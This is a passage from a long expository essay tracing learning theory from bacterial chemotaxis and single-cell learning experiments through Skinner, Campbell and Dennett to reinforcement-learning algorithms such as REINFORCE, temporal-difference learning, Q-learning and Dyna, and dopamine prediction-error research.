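Natural selection produced the rule the cell follows. Mutations changed the receptors and enzymes, and cells whose changes helped them find food left more descendants. In *Bacillus subtilis*, a soil bacterium, many of the same proteins work in the opposite way. Attractants make CheA more active, and CheY with phosphate promotes runs. Rao and colleagues point out that the two species still behave almost identically, and conclude that evolution has kept the control strategy while changing the circuit.

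A lineage can evolve responses that look like prediction. As *E. coli* passes through the gut, it usually encounters lactose before another sugar, maltose. In 2009 Amir Mitchell and colleagues showed that lactose switches on some of the genes the cell will need for maltose, but maltose does not switch on the genes for lactose. Cells that had been exposed to lactose first also did better when they moved to maltose.

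This resembles classical conditioning, with lactose as the bell and maltose as the food. A dog that hears the bell many times without food gradually stops drooling because of its own experience. When Mitchell's group exposed *E. coli* to lactose without maltose over many generations, the evolved strains also lost their response to lactose, but because mutations appeared in some cells and their descendants replaced the rest.

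A year earlier, Ilias Tagkopoulos and colleagues had found a similar link between warmth and low oxygen, which *E. coli* encounters together when it enters a mammal. Warmth alone changed the activity of many genes in the same way as a fall in oxygen. The link weakened quickly when the researchers bred the bacteria in conditions where warmth no longer signalled low oxygen. They described this as a form of associative learning.

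The description fits the lineage but not the individual cell. A newborn bacterium responds correctly to lactose without ever having encountered maltose, and if the order of the sugars changes during its life, it keeps preparing for the wrong one. A lineage can adjust only to conditions that last for many generations, and the cells that fail to reproduce are lost in the process. No individual needs a model of the gut, because selection can favour a link between lactose and the maltose genes without anything representing why the link is useful.

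### Single cells that may learn

Larger single-celled organisms are better candidates. *Stentor roeselii*, a trumpet-shaped pond organism, anchors itself by its narrow end and sweeps food into its mouth with beating hairs called cilia. In 1902 Jennings directed a stream of irritating red particles at it. At first it did nothing. Then it bent away several times, and when that failed it briefly reversed its cilia to push the particles back. Next it contracted into its tube, came out and contracted again, without returning to the earlier responses. Finally it broke free and swam off.

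An attempt to repeat this in 1967 failed, but the experimenters used another species, *Stentor coeruleus*, which swims away more readily. In 2019 Joseph Dexter, Sudhakaran Prabakaran and Jeremy Gunawardena returned to *S. roeselii*, using tiny plastic beads as the irritant. Individual cells varied a great deal and often skipped steps, but overall they tended to reverse their cilia or bend before contracting, and to contract before letting go. Once a cell had begun contracting, its choice between contracting again and letting go looked like a fair coin toss.

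The modern experiment largely confirms Jennings's description, but the sequence need not be learning. The cell could be following a fixed rule, moving on to the next response if the irritation continues, with a short memory of how far through the sequence it has got. The coin toss fits such a rule, since contracting repeatedly without success did not make the cell more likely to try something else. If *Stentor* learned from results, a cell that had escaped the beads by contracting should contract earlier the next time, unlike one that had escaped by bending.

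The evidence is stronger for a simpler kind of learning, which psychologists call habituation. If an experimenter taps a dish of *S. coeruleus* repeatedly, the cells gradually stop contracting, though they still respond to a harder tap. In 2023 Deepa Rajan and colleagues found that each cell changes in a single step, which the group's smooth average hides, as in the example of the ten cats. In 2024 Lina Eckert and colleagues showed mathematically that simple chemical circuits with negative feedback, the principle behind methylation in *E. coli*, can produce the main features of habituation to a single stimulus. But the cell's response changes because the stimulus is repeated, not because of what the cell's own movements achieved.

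Beatrice Gelber made a stronger claim about another single-celled animal, *Paramecium aurelia*. In experiments she published in 1952, she lowered a platinum wire into a culture 40 times, and every third time she coated it with bacteria, which paramecia eat. Afterwards, more paramecia gathered on a clean wire in that culture than in cultures where the wire had always been clean. Gelber took this as evidence that food had reinforced the approach to the wire.

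Donald Jensen, who later criticised the worm experiments, objected that bacteria must have come off the wire into the water. Paramecia would stay where the food was, and so would be near the wire when it was lowered again. Like the earthworms that marked their own maze, they would seem to remember when they were only responding to their surroundings. Gelber rejected this explanation, but most psychologists accepted it and her work was forgotten.

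In 2021 Samuel Gershman, who later took part in the failed attempts to condition planarians, joined Gunawardena and two other colleagues in reviewing the dispute. They argued that the critics had not disproved Gelber's results and that researchers should look for learning in single cells again. Their argument is a good reason to repeat her experiments, but it isn't enough to accept her results. Even if the experiments were repeated successfully, we still wouldn't know whether the conditioning was classical or instrumental, because the paramecia had to approach the wire to eat from it.

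In 2019, Ildefonso De la Fuente and colleagues reported an experiment on amoebae, which normally crawl towards the negative side of an electric field. After a period in which a chemical attractant came from the positive side, many crawled that way when the field was on without the attractant. If the result holds up, it is much closer to classical conditioning than to trial-and-error learning, since the field and the attractant came together whatever the amoeba did.

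## Variation and selection as a general theory of behaviour, from 1948

Natural selection gave *E. coli* its rule for finding food by keeping the cells whose chance mutations helped. Thorndike's cats learned to open their boxes in a similar way, by keeping movements that had happened to work. From the middle of the twentieth century, several psychologists and philosophers argued that evolution, learning from reward and thought are all the same process, in which something produces variants and something else keeps the good ones. The variants are inherited designs in evolution, actions in reward learning and ideas in thought. If they are right, a planner also learns by trial and error, but carries out the trials in its head.

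### Pigeons and a clock

The Law of Effect requires only that a reward follow an action, not that the action cause it. In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner describes an experiment that removed the causal link. He put hungry pigeons in a cage for a few minutes a day, and a clock swung a food hopper within reach every 15 seconds, whatever the bird was doing. Six of the eight birds developed actions so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly when they counted them. One bird turned anticlockwise two or three times between meals, another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and two swung their heads from side to side.

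Skinner attributed the behaviour to coincidence. If a bird happens to be turning when the hopper arrives, it turns more often, which makes it more likely to be turning when the hopper next arrives. Timberlake and Lucas (1985) describe this as a positive feedback loop. One bird, fed once a minute, began hopping from its right foot to its left, and made more than 10,000 further hops after Skinner switched off the clock. The hopping returned when he restarted the clock. But after he let the hopping die out a second time and restarted the clock again, the bird began walking about the cage instead. This favours Skinner's explanation, because the bird, the cage and the clock were the same, and only what the bird happened to be doing when food arrived could have differed.

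In *The "Superstition" Experiment*, Staddon and Simmelhag (1971) looked more closely at when each action occurred. They gave four pigeons food regardless of what the birds did, either every 12 seconds or at irregular intervals averaging 8 seconds. An observer pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of activity, second by second.

After weeks of daily sessions with food every 12 seconds, each bird had a regular routine. For the first several seconds after a meal, it might turn in circles, flap its wings or peck the floor, depending on the bird. From about six to eight seconds after the meal until the next one, all four birds pecked at the wall where the food appeared. Staddon and Simmelhag suspect that some of Skinner's rituals were the kind of activity that came soon after a meal. Those activities rarely came just before food, so accidental reward explains them poorly.

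It explains the pecking no better. In the first few sessions, three of the four birds spent more time with their heads in the food opening than on anything else. They were most often doing this when food arrived, so reward should have strengthened it. Instead it stopped abruptly and pecking took its place. One bird switched between its seventh and eighth sessions, and it had not pecked the wall in any earlier session, so reward can't have strengthened its pecking before the switch.

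Food makes pigeons peck, and the time since the last meal may have come to signal food, as in classical conditioning, and so made them peck too. Staddon and Simmelhag cite a 1969 experiment in which pigeons pecked a key that lit up shortly before food. They kept pecking even when each peck turned off the light and cancelled the meal. Classical conditioning leaves it unclear why the birds peck at the wall or the key in particular.

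The experiment led them to separate two questions that the Law of Effect had combined. Reward selects among behaviours, but a psychologist must also explain where those behaviours come from, whether from past experience, signals or the habits of the species. They argue that attributing the pecking to accidental reward would be like breeding white mice for 20 generations without selecting for colour, then attributing their white coats to "accidental selection".

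They then propose that reward only eliminates unsuccessful behaviours and never strengthens successful ones. Their results don't establish this because, as they admit, one action would come to predominate in either case.

### Campbell's blind variation

In 1960 the psychologist Donald Campbell turned variation and selection into a general theory of how anyone gains knowledge. The process, which he called blind variation and selective retention, needs a way of producing variants, a consistent test for choosing among them, and a way of preserving those that pass. A search can be systematic and still be blind. A thief who tries every combination of a lock in order searches blindly, because he has no reason to expect one combination to work rather than another.

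Most thinking doesn't look like this. A plumber who finds a leak has a good idea of what will stop it. *The Principle of Blind Variation*, an essay that follows Campbell, replies that such expectations come from remembering what worked in earlier trial and error. That may be true of the plumber's knowledge, but it doesn't make her present choice blind. The model-based animal in the T-maze may have found out where each arm leads by wandering into both. Once it knows, it can avoid the spoiled cheese without another trial. Calling its choice blind because of the earlier wandering ignores the difference between searching for an answer and knowing it.

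Simonton (2013), in *Creative Thought as Blind Variation and Selective Retention*, partly blames half a century of unresolved argument on both sides' failure to define "blindness". He describes an idea by how likely it was to occur, how useful it proved, and how much the thinker knew about its usefulness beforehand. This allows for degrees of blindness, from the plumber, who knows a great deal beforehand, to the thief, who knows nothing.

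### Dennett's argument

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (1974) tried to show in *Why the Law of Effect will not Go Away* that every adequate psychology must include a process of this kind. The paper begins with the poet Paul Valéry's remark that "It takes two to invent anything". Valéry meant two parts of one mind, one that makes up combinations and another that chooses among them.

The version of the paper reprinted in *Brainstorms* (1981 edition) starts from the rule that a psychological explanation fails if it contains something whose own cleverness is left unexplained. Economists can assume that buyers and sellers are fairly clever, but psychologists have to explain how anything comes to be clever. An explanation that relies on a wise creator would break this rule, and so would one that relies on a little man in the head who reads a map and decides where to turn.

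Natural selection satisfies the rule, because inherited differences and unequal survival are enough to produce wings that look well designed. The Law of Effect satisfies it too, since an animal can act more or less at random and a reward can mechanically strengthen one of its actions. Dennett thinks behaviourists were right to value this, but that their version of the law was too weak. People and monkeys often choose a good action they have never tried. To explain such cases, behaviourists had to assume rewards or past experiences they had no evidence for. For example, they assumed a curiosity drive to explain latent learning.

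Dennett's solution is to let selection happen inside the animal. Suppose part of an animal's brain reacts to each action the animal might perform, making that action more or less likely before the animal performs it. Dennett calls this an inner environment. In some animals it will favour useless or harmful actions, but the few in which it happens to favour actions that would succeed will leave more descendants. Natural selection can therefore produce a good inner environment without an intelligent designer, and learning can then improve it during the animal's life.

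Dennett also tries to prove that all genuine learning must work by generating candidates and testing them. He argues that the information in a learner's new design must come from somewhere. If a programmer supplies all of it, the system has not redesigned itself. If the old design already guaranteed the new one, whatever produced the old design also determined the new one. So something arbitrary must contribute, either a random event inside the system or whatever happens to reach it from outside. For the result to be an improvement more often than chance would allow, the old design must be able to reject bad contributions.

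Dennett's conclusion doesn't follow. The model-free animal in the T-maze corrects its stored value for a left turn by adding a fraction of the prediction error. It tries out turns, but it doesn't try out several new values and keep the best, because the error already determines whether to raise or lower the old one. If we said that the formula "tests" whatever food the animal finds, then any system that responds in an orderly way to its surroundings would count as generating and testing, and we would learn very little from Dennett's conclusion.

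### The ladder and Popper's remark

In two books from the 1990s, *Darwin's Dangerous Idea* and *Kinds of Minds*, Dennett arranged the forms of selection as a tower or ladder. These are its first three levels.

| Creature | What varies | What selects | What a bad variant can cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwinian | inherited designs | survival and reproduction | the creature's life |
| Skinnerian | actions | reward and punishment | time, injury or worse |
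| Popperian | actions it considers | their predicted results | a moment's thought |

Above these he placed Gregorian creatures, which use language and other social tools to benefit from trials that others have made.

The philosopher Karl Popper held that living things act on guesses about the world, many of them unconscious. An amoeba may die if its guess is wrong, whereas Einstein could write his guess down, look for mistakes and abandon it unharmed. Dennett borrows Popper's phrase that foresight "permits our hypotheses to die in our stead". The model-based animal in the T-maze rejects a bad option without having to try it when it predicts spoiled cheese on the left and turns right.

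The step from Skinnerian to Popperian creatures is the hardest to explain, because an animal needs some way of predicting results before it can select among predictions. Dennett (2019) admitted he had "skimped" on how this step could have evolved, and offered only a sketch.

### Learning without selecting among trials

Godfrey-Smith objects that the ladder leaves out classical conditioning. An animal can learn to run to its feeding spot when a bell announces grain without trying several responses and keeping the best. It could learn this even if it were unable to tell good results from bad. He calls such animals Humean, after David Hume, who thought ideas that occur together come to prompt each other.

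A very simple circuit could learn to start a run at the sound of a bell. One nerve cell responds to grain and sets off a second cell that starts the running. A third responds to the bell and connects to the same second cell, but too weakly to set it off. If the connection between two cells grows stronger whenever both are active, each pairing of bell and grain strengthens the link from the bell cell, until the bell alone starts the run. Nothing in the circuit registers whether running did any good. To learn from reward, an animal also needs some way for the results of an action to affect whatever produced the action.

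Dennett could answer that natural selection built the circuit, and Godfrey-Smith accepts that selection comes first in this sense. But the circuit itself does not work by selection. The pigeons that began pecking as mealtime approached are probably another example.

The boundary between the two kinds of learning is open to dispute. The biologist Björn Brembs points out that a rat rewarded for pressing a lever may have learned that the experience of pressing predicts food, which sounds like classical conditioning. Godfrey-Smith replies convincingly that expecting food after a press does not make a rat press. A rat that could learn only by classical conditioning would have to wait until the lever happened to go down.

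### How much counts as looking ahead?

In some of his discussions, Dennett counts a creature as Popperian if it uses any information from its surroundings to filter the new behaviours it tries. He accepts that fish qualify by this standard. Godfrey-Smith objects that classical conditioning would be enough too. A bird that has learned that a rustle comes before a cat may stay in its tree when it hears a rustle, ruling out flying down without considering what would happen if it did.

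Stored values in the T-maze would also qualify, since they steer the animal away from the worse arm. The word would then cover both learning animals in the maze, even though only one of them works out where its turn will lead. Godfrey-Smith would reserve the word for animals that assess an action's consequences before performing it. People clearly do this, and he thinks some other mammals and some birds may too.

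He also doubts that abilities beyond reward learning come in a fixed order. Bees trained to choose the larger of two objects will choose the larger of a new pair, even when the smaller one looks more like the object that earned them food. Honeybees seem to use maps to find their way home. Neither ability requires understanding causes.

An animal that sees the wind shake fruit from a branch may learn to look for fruit on windy days, but if it understands the cause, it can shake the branch itself. In 2014 Alex Taylor and colleagues gave New Caledonian crows a similar problem with a puzzle box. The crows repeated actions that had brought them food but, unlike two-year-old children, did not produce the new action that their experience of the box should have suggested.

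Animals can also learn by imitation instead of trial and error, as both stingrays and tortoises have shown. Copying takes less effort than trial and error, so in a model that Alan Rogers published in 1989, copiers spread through a population of learners. As copiers become common, more of them copy other copiers, whose behaviour may be out of date if conditions have changed. The population settles into a stable mix of copiers and learners, in which the average animal does no better than when every animal learned for itself.

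Godfrey-Smith therefore replaces the upper part of the ladder with a network, where several paths lead away from reward learning and some rejoin. An animal might come to plan through causal reasoning, or perhaps through abstraction. This fits the evidence better than a single sequence, although nobody has properly tested for most of the missing abilities.

### Which animals learn from reward

For the lower part of the ladder, Godfrey-Smith relies on a 2013 survey of invertebrates by Clint Perry, Andrew Barron and Ken Cheng. They found reports of classical conditioning in most of the major animal groups with a left and right side, including the nematode *Caenorhabditis elegans*, which has 302 neurons. They also accepted one report from a sea anemone. Reports of instrumental learning were much patchier, covering bees, crabs, crickets and some molluscs, but not spiders, wasps, millipedes or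 any worm.

In the survey, every animal that learned from reward could also learn by classical conditioning, but many could learn only by classical conditioning. This would rank Humean creatures between Darwinian and Skinnerian ones. The scattered distribution of instrumental learning among animals also suggests that it evolved several times.

The planarian maze experiments, already half a century old when the survey appeared, don't fit this account. Planarians may even reverse the proposed order, because the maze experiments are more persuasive than the evidence that planarians learn by classical conditioning. But neither line of evidence is secure enough to make planarians a clear counterexample.

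A gap in the survey is weak evidence that an animal can't learn something. Perry and colleagues listed what experimenters had shown, and acknowledged that an inability to learn is hard to prove. The experimenter may have used the wrong stimulus, and negative results are harder to publish. Some results are also hard to classify. For example, *C. elegans* avoids food that has made it sick, which could be learning from the results of eating or learning that a taste predicts illness.

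### What survives of Dennett's argument

Dennett's rule about explanation still holds despite these objections. A psychologist who claims that a rat consults a map must explain how the rat reads the map and chooses, without assuming a clever reader inside the rat. Dennett's account of how natural selection could produce an inner judge also remains possible.

His claim that all learning is selection does not hold. To judge actions internally, an animal needs to know what they lead to. It can learn much of this through conditioning, or by walking through a maze that contains no food, without trying several responses and keeping the one that works. The inner Law of Effect is more convincing as a description of choice, since an animal that compares left with right before it turns is considering two options and rejecting one.

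Even there, the description does not help an experimenter distinguish an animal that plans from one that repeats whatever has worked before, because Dennett would call both processes selection.

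## The Law of Effect becomes an algorithm, in the 1980s and 1990s

Dennett valued the Law of Effect because a mechanism with no intelligence could carry it out. Building such a mechanism requires a formula for how much a reward strengthens a response and a way to divide the credit when a long series of actions leads to a single reward. Thorndike provided neither.

### Equations, matchboxes and neurons

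In 1951 the psychologist Robert Bush and the statistician Frederick Mosteller wrote the law as an equation. If *p* is the probability of a response, then after a trial it becomes

*p* + *a*(1 − *p*) − *bp*,

where *a* depends on the reward and *b* on any punishment or effort. With *a* at 0.1 and *b* at 0, one reward raises a probability of 0.50 to 0.55, and a second raises it to 0.595. Each reward closes a tenth of the remaining gap, so learning slows down as the response becomes more certain.

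Around 1960 Donald Michie, a British researcher, built a machine out of 304 matchboxes that learned noughts and crosses. Each box stood for a position and held coloured beads that stood for moves. Michie chose each move by drawing a bead at random from the box for the current position. After a win he added three more beads of the drawn colour to each box he had used, and after a loss he removed the beads he had drawn. The boxes formed a policy that improved with practice, without any prediction of how the opponent would reply.

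Michie rewarded or punished all the moves of a game together, so if the machine opened well and then lost through one blunder, the good opening became less likely too. Marvin Minsky had run into a similar problem in 1951 with SNARC, a machine that learned mazes. The Engines of Our Ingenuity, a radio series, illustrates the problem with a computer that wins at chess after 50 moves. Rewarding only the last few moves would ignore the earlier ones that made the win possible. Computer scientists call this the credit-assignment problem.

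In the 1970s, Harry Klopf, a researcher with the US Air Force, proposed that each neuron follows its own version of the Law of Effect, much as Thorndike had guessed. Andrew Barto and his student Richard Sutton examined Klopf's idea at the University of Massachusetts and later developed many of the methods that computer scientists still use.

### Changing the policy directly

Williams (1992), in *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning*, described a family of rules called REINFORCE, which change a policy without storing any values. Suppose the animal in the T-maze keeps one number for each arm, *L* for left and *R* for right. These numbers are preferences. They don't estimate how much food an arm holds, and serve only to set the odds. The probability of turning left is

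e<sup>*L*</sup> / (e<sup>*L*</sup> + e<sup>*R*</sup>),

so equal preferences give even odds. After each trip, the animal changes each preference by

rate × (reward − baseline) × gradient of the log probability of the action taken.

The rate sets the step size, and the animal judges the reward against the baseline. The gradient measures how fast the logarithm of the probability of the turn the animal just made would rise if that preference rose. It equals 1 minus the arm's probability for the arm the animal chose, and the negative of the arm's probability for the other arm.

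Suppose both preferences are 0, and the animal turns left and gets a reward of 1. With a rate of 0.1 and a baseline of 0, *L* rises by 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or 0.05, and *R* falls by 0.05. The gap is now 0.1, which raises the probability of turning left from 0.50 to about 0.525. A reward of 2 would have doubled both changes, which fits Thorndike's claim that greater satisfaction has a greater effect.

Williams proved that, on average, these changes raise the expected reward. The expected reward is the sum, over both arms, of each arm's probability times its reward. When a preference changes slightly, this sum changes by each arm's reward times the change in its probability. A small change in a probability equals the probability times the change in its logarithm, so the slope of the expected reward is

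the sum over arms of probability × reward × gradient of the log probability.

That sum is the average of reward × gradient over the turns the animal makes, so the animal can estimate the slope by acting and seeing what it gets. It has to know its own policy and the reward it received, but not what the other arm holds or where either arm leads. Williams suggested that "non-model-based" might describe his algorithms better than "simple", the word in his title.

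The baseline doesn't affect the average change, but it greatly affects the change after any one trip. With cheese worth 10, grain worth 4 and a baseline of 0, even a trip to the grain makes the animal more likely to turn right again, because 4 is above the baseline. The table shows the probability of turning left after one trip, starting from even odds with a rate of 0.1.

| The animal's trip | Baseline 0 | Baseline 7 |
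|---|---|---|
| Left, to the cheese | 0.73 | 0.57 |
| Right, to the grain | 0.40 | 0.57 |

With a baseline of 7, every trip makes the animal more likely to choose the better arm. With a baseline of 0, a few early trips to the grain can make the animal so likely to go right that it hardly ever tries left again. Williams notes that such a learner has some chance of settling permanently on the worse choice.

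Programmers usually set the baseline near the average reward so far or, for language models, near the average reward for a group of answers to the same question. A reward below the baseline then weakens the action that led to it, which restores the half of the Law of Effect that Thorndike dropped.

For tasks with many steps and one reward at the end, Williams added up the gradients for all the actions and multiplied the total by the reward minus the baseline. This spreads credit evenly over the whole run, as Michie did with his beads. A cat that learned this way would strengthen biting the bars along with clawing the loop every time the door opened. It would still improve eventually, because only clawing the loop appears in every successful run. Williams reports that this version of the algorithm was especially slow.

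### Learning from the next prediction

A learner can assign credit more precisely if it doesn't wait for the final result. Sutton (1988), in *Learning to Predict by the Methods of Temporal Differences*, gives the example of a forecaster who predicts each day whether it will rain on Saturday. On Monday he puts the chance at 50 per cent, and on Tuesday at 75 per cent. He could wait until Saturday to correct all the week's forecasts. With Sutton's method, he raises his forecast for days like Monday as soon as he makes the higher forecast on Tuesday.

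The same method can teach an animal the value of each place in a maze. Each time it moves, it updates the value of the place it has just left:

new value = old value + rate × (reward + discount × value of next place − old value).

The part in brackets is the prediction error. The discount is a number between 0 and 1 that makes distant rewards count for less, and it is 1 in the examples here.

Suppose a corridor runs through places A, B and C to food worth 10. All values start at 0 and the rate is 0.5.

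| After trip | Value of A | Value of B | Value of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 5 |
| 2 | 0 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 3 | 1.25 | 5 | 8.75 |
| 4 | 3.13 | 6.88 | 9.38 |

On the first trip, nothing surprises the animal until it reaches the food, so only C gains value. On the second trip, the animal walks from B into C, which now has a value of 5. It hasn't eaten yet, but its prediction has risen by 5, and half of that error is added to B's value. On the third trip, A gains value too. If the animal keeps making the trip, all three values approach 10.

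Learning from a prediction can work better than learning from the actual result, even when the result is only moments away. Sutton illustrates this with a board game. Suppose a player knows from long experience that a certain position leads to defeat 90 per cent of the time. A new position then leads to that bad one, but the player gets lucky and wins. A learner that goes by the result will rate the new position as a winning one, while Sutton's method will rate it as poor because it led to a position that usually loses. This advantage depends on long experience. Early in training, most of the learner's values are wrong, and it passes those errors back to earlier positions.

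Sutton also described versions in which each error corrects the values of several earlier places, with less effect on the more distant ones. If the effect halves with each step back, the first meal in the corridor adds 5 to C, 2.5 to B and 1.25 to A. A fading trace of this kind expresses Thorndike's guess about delayed rewards in numbers. If the trace loses a tenth of its remaining strength every second, 59 per cent is left after five seconds, 0.5 per cent after fifty, and practically nothing after five hundred.

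Arthur Samuel had used a similar method in a draughts program in 1959, adjusting the score of each position towards the score of the one that followed. But the Law of Effect involves choosing actions as well as predicting. An animal could learn the values in the corridor just as well if someone carried it from A to C. Barto and his co-authors (1990) treated the method both as a model of classical conditioning and as a tool for engineers.

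To learn what to do, a program has to use the error to change its actions. In 1983 Barto, Sutton and Charles Anderson wrote a program that learned to balance a pole on a moving cart. One part, the critic, learned values, and the other, the actor, held a tendency towards each action. A positive error strengthened the tendency towards the action the program had just taken, and a negative error weakened it.

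This arrangement explains why Skinner was wise to teach his rats that the sound of the food dispenser meant food before he connected the lever. When a press then produced the sound, the rat's prediction of food jumped, and this prediction error could strengthen the tendency to press before the rat reached the tray.

### Q-learning

Christopher Watkins, then at Philips Research Laboratories in England, recalls in Royal Holloway's *Turing Award 2025* how he came to a simpler method. Bored during a talk at a 1987 conference, he asked the speaker whether he had done any work on animal learning. The speaker replied that it had "all been done", but Sutton liked the question and gave Watkins some of his papers, including the one on the pole. In the company library, Watkins then found a 1962 textbook on dynamic programming, a method of calculating the best policy from a complete description of a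 task. He wondered what a small animal could learn if it lived inside the task without such a description.

His answer was to store a value, *Q*, for each action in each place. After every step, the animal updates the *Q* of the action it took:

new *Q* = old *Q* + rate × (reward + discount × highest *Q* in the next place − old *Q*).

The animal judges an action as though it will make the best available choice from then on, even if it is still exploring. It usually takes the action with the highest *Q*, so it needs no separate actor. After each action, it uses the place it reaches to correct one number, then forgets that the action led there.

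Watkins and Dayan (1992), in *Q-learning*, proved that the values become correct as long as the learner keeps trying every action in every place. In practice this can take an enormous number of trials. Watkins teaches with a simulated grid of 500 by 500 cells, which has a million values to learn if each cell allows four moves. In his pictures, the values spread slowly outwards from the target, and the learner gets stuck in "path habits" that are far from the best routes. Starting with high values everywhere would make it explore more, but far too much in a large task. Watkins concludes that reinforcement learning is only half an algorithm, and the other half is the control of exploration.

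Researchers had not yet agreed which of these learners had a model. Williams thought that a *Q* value could count as a small local model of future reward, and pointed out that REINFORCE lacked even that. But a *Q* value doesn't record what an action leads to, which an animal needs to know when its food goes bad.

### Five bad visits

After its training in the T-maze, the model-free animal has values of 10 for left and 4 for right. It has since fallen ill from cheese at home, so the left arm now pays 0. Each trip involves a single choice, so there is no next value to add, and the Q-learning rule reduces to

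new value = old value + rate × (reward − old value).

With a rate of 0.2, each visit to the cheese removes a fifth of what is left of the left value.

| Bad visits | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value of left | 10 | 8 | 6.4 | 5.12 | 4.10 | 3.28 |
| Value of right | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The animal still favours the left arm after four bad visits. The fifth lowers the left arm's value to about 3.3, below the right arm's.

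A higher rate would help here, since at 0.5 the animal switches to the grain after only two bad visits. But a high rate also makes it overreact to chance. At 0.7, it would switch if someone forgot to put out the cheese just once.

An animal with only preferences may take even longer to change. Suppose it turns left 95 per cent of the time, its learning rate is 0.1 and its baseline stays at 10. It would need twelve bad visits in a row before it became more likely to turn right than left. The gradient is small for an action that is nearly certain, so the first few disappointments hardly change the odds.

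The planner recalculates both values at the junction, so it turns right without making any bad visits.

### Learning from imagined steps

A learner can also use a model to train its stored values. Sutton describes one such design, called Dyna, in *Integrated Modeling and Control Based on Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Programming*. After each real step, the program updates its values as usual and records what the action led to. It then simulates some steps. For each one, it picks a place and an action, looks up in its model what would follow, and updates its values as if it had taken the step.

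Sutton tested Dyna on a grid of six by nine cells with some barriers and a reward only at the goal. He compared versions that ran 0, 10 and 100 simulated steps for every real one. With 100 simulated steps, the program usually found the shortest route by its fourth trip. Halfway through the second trip, the version without simulation had learned only the last step before the goal, while the version with 100 simulated steps had learned what to do across much of the maze. The simulated steps had spread the value of the goal backwards without the program revisiting those cells.

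Learning like this could explain why errors fell so suddenly in Tolman and Honzik's maze. A rat would have built a model of the maze during the ten days without food there, and after its first meal in the maze it could have rehearsed the routes in its home cage. By the next day, every junction would have a useful value, so the rat would not have to compare routes as it ran.

Dyna makes it harder to say what counts as looking ahead, because it can use a model to predict the results of actions long before it has to choose one. As Sutton writes in *Dyna, an Integrated Architecture for Learning, Planning, and Reacting*, "no planning intervenes between perception and action". At the junction, the program only compares stored numbers, as the model-free animal does.

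Dyna could still pass the spoiled-cheese test. With a learning rate of 0.2, it would have to imagine five left turns between falling ill and returning to the maze. Its model would also have to link the left arm to cheese, and cheese to its current value. If the model recorded only that a left turn gives a reward of 10, Dyna would keep training on the old reward. An animal that avoids the cheese on its first run has therefore used a model, but it may have done so before returning to the maze.

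The usefulness of imagined steps depends on the accuracy of the model. In one experiment, Sutton blocked the short path after 1,000 steps and opened a longer one. Two versions of Dyna based on Q-learning found the new path after about 800 steps, while a version with an actor and a critic received almost no further reward. In another experiment, he opened a shortcut after 3,000 steps and left the old path unchanged. Because the old path still worked, two of the three programs kept using it and never found the shortcut.

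The program that found the shortcut kept rechecking actions because Sutton had given it a bonus for trying them. The bonus for each action grew with the square root of the time since the program had last tried it in the maze itself. Before the shortcut opened, this program received slightly less reward than it could have, because it spent time rechecking parts of the maze that hadn't changed.

Dyna eases the trade-off between stored values, which take many real trials to learn, and planning, which takes a lot of computation before each choice. It does its computing between choices, but if its model is wrong, it can practise the same errors thousands of times. O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, in *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making*, suggest that animals keep both kinds of control because they sometimes have time to plan and sometimes have to act at once. For example, a predator stalking its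 prey can plan, but the prey has to run immediately.

The designs can also be mixed in other ways. In a 1992 editorial, Sutton reported that Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program, trained by temporal differences, played as well as expert humans. The program learned the values of positions from experience without a model, but when choosing a move it used the rules of the game as a model to work out which position each legal move would produce.

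### Dopamine and the prediction error

Certain neurons deep in the brain release a chemical called dopamine. In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague compared temporal-difference learning with recordings Schultz had made from these neurons in monkeys. When a monkey received a drop of juice unexpectedly, the neurons fired in a short burst. Once the monkey had learned that a signal came before the juice, the neurons fired in response to the signal and no longer responded to the juice. If the juice did not follow the signal, their firing dropped below its normal rate at the moment the juice was due.

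The prediction error follows the same pattern. Say the juice is worth 1. Before training, the monkey expects nothing, so the error when the juice arrives is 1. After training, the unexpected signal raises the prediction from 0 to 1, so the error at the signal is 1. When the juice arrives, the error is 1 − 1, or 0. If it doesn't arrive, the error is 0 − 1, or −1.

O'Doherty and colleagues note that dopamine neurons have dense connections to the striatum, where such a signal could adjust stored values. There is also evidence that the signal causes learning. In 2013 Elizabeth Steinberg and colleagues used light to activate rats' dopamine neurons just as an expected reward arrived. The rats then learned about a new cue that they would otherwise have ignored because it added no new information.

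The expectation behind a prediction error could come from a stored value or from a calculation, so none of this shows that the animal lacks a model. Drummond and Niv report that learning in the brain circuit for goal-directed choice seems not to depend on dopamine, but they add that this view may be too simple.

Some researchers doubt that dopamine signals this error. In 2022 Huijeong Jeong, Vijay Namboodiri and colleagues proposed that it helps an animal work backwards from a reward to its cause. They gave mice sugar water at random times and found that the dopamine response grew with experience, whereas a prediction error should not grow as a reward becomes familiar. Namboodiri's laboratory has since found that mice need about a tenth as many pairings of cue and reward when the pairings are ten times further apart. This is hard to reconcile with a fixed learning rate, under which mice should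 learn about the same amount from each pairing.

In 2025 Lechen Qian, Naoshige Uchida and colleagues defended the prediction-error account with a different test. They trained mice to expect a reward after a cue, then gave some of them extra rewards between trials. When the extra rewards came without warning, the mice licked less at the original cue and their dopamine response to it fell. When another cue came before the extra rewards, the mice kept responding to the original one. Temporal-difference learning, unlike the backward-looking theory, reproduces both results if the model treats the wait between trials as a situation with its own value. This is good evidence for the older account, but the result depends on how the modeller divides time into situations, which leaves a lot of room to fit the data.

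Dopamine may also signal more than one kind of error. In *Computational approaches to habits in a model-free world*, Pauli, Cockburn and colleagues (2017) point out that well-practised animals keep making a habitual response after it stops being rewarded, even though a series of negative reward errors should soon weaken it. Pauli and colleagues suggest that repeating an action strengthens it regardless of reward, which is close to Thorndike's Law of Exercise.

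Francesca Greenstreet, Marcus Stephenson-Jones and colleagues found a possible mechanism in 2025. They trained mice to go left or right depending on a sound, and measured dopamine at the rear end of the striatum. The dopamine signal there tracked how unexpected the movement was, not how good the reward was. Altering this signal changed how strongly the mice linked a sound with a movement. In the researchers' computer models, an animal could not learn from the movement signal which choice earned a reward, but the signal could make a choice more stable once reward errors had established it.

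## Tests that tell habits from plans, from 1981

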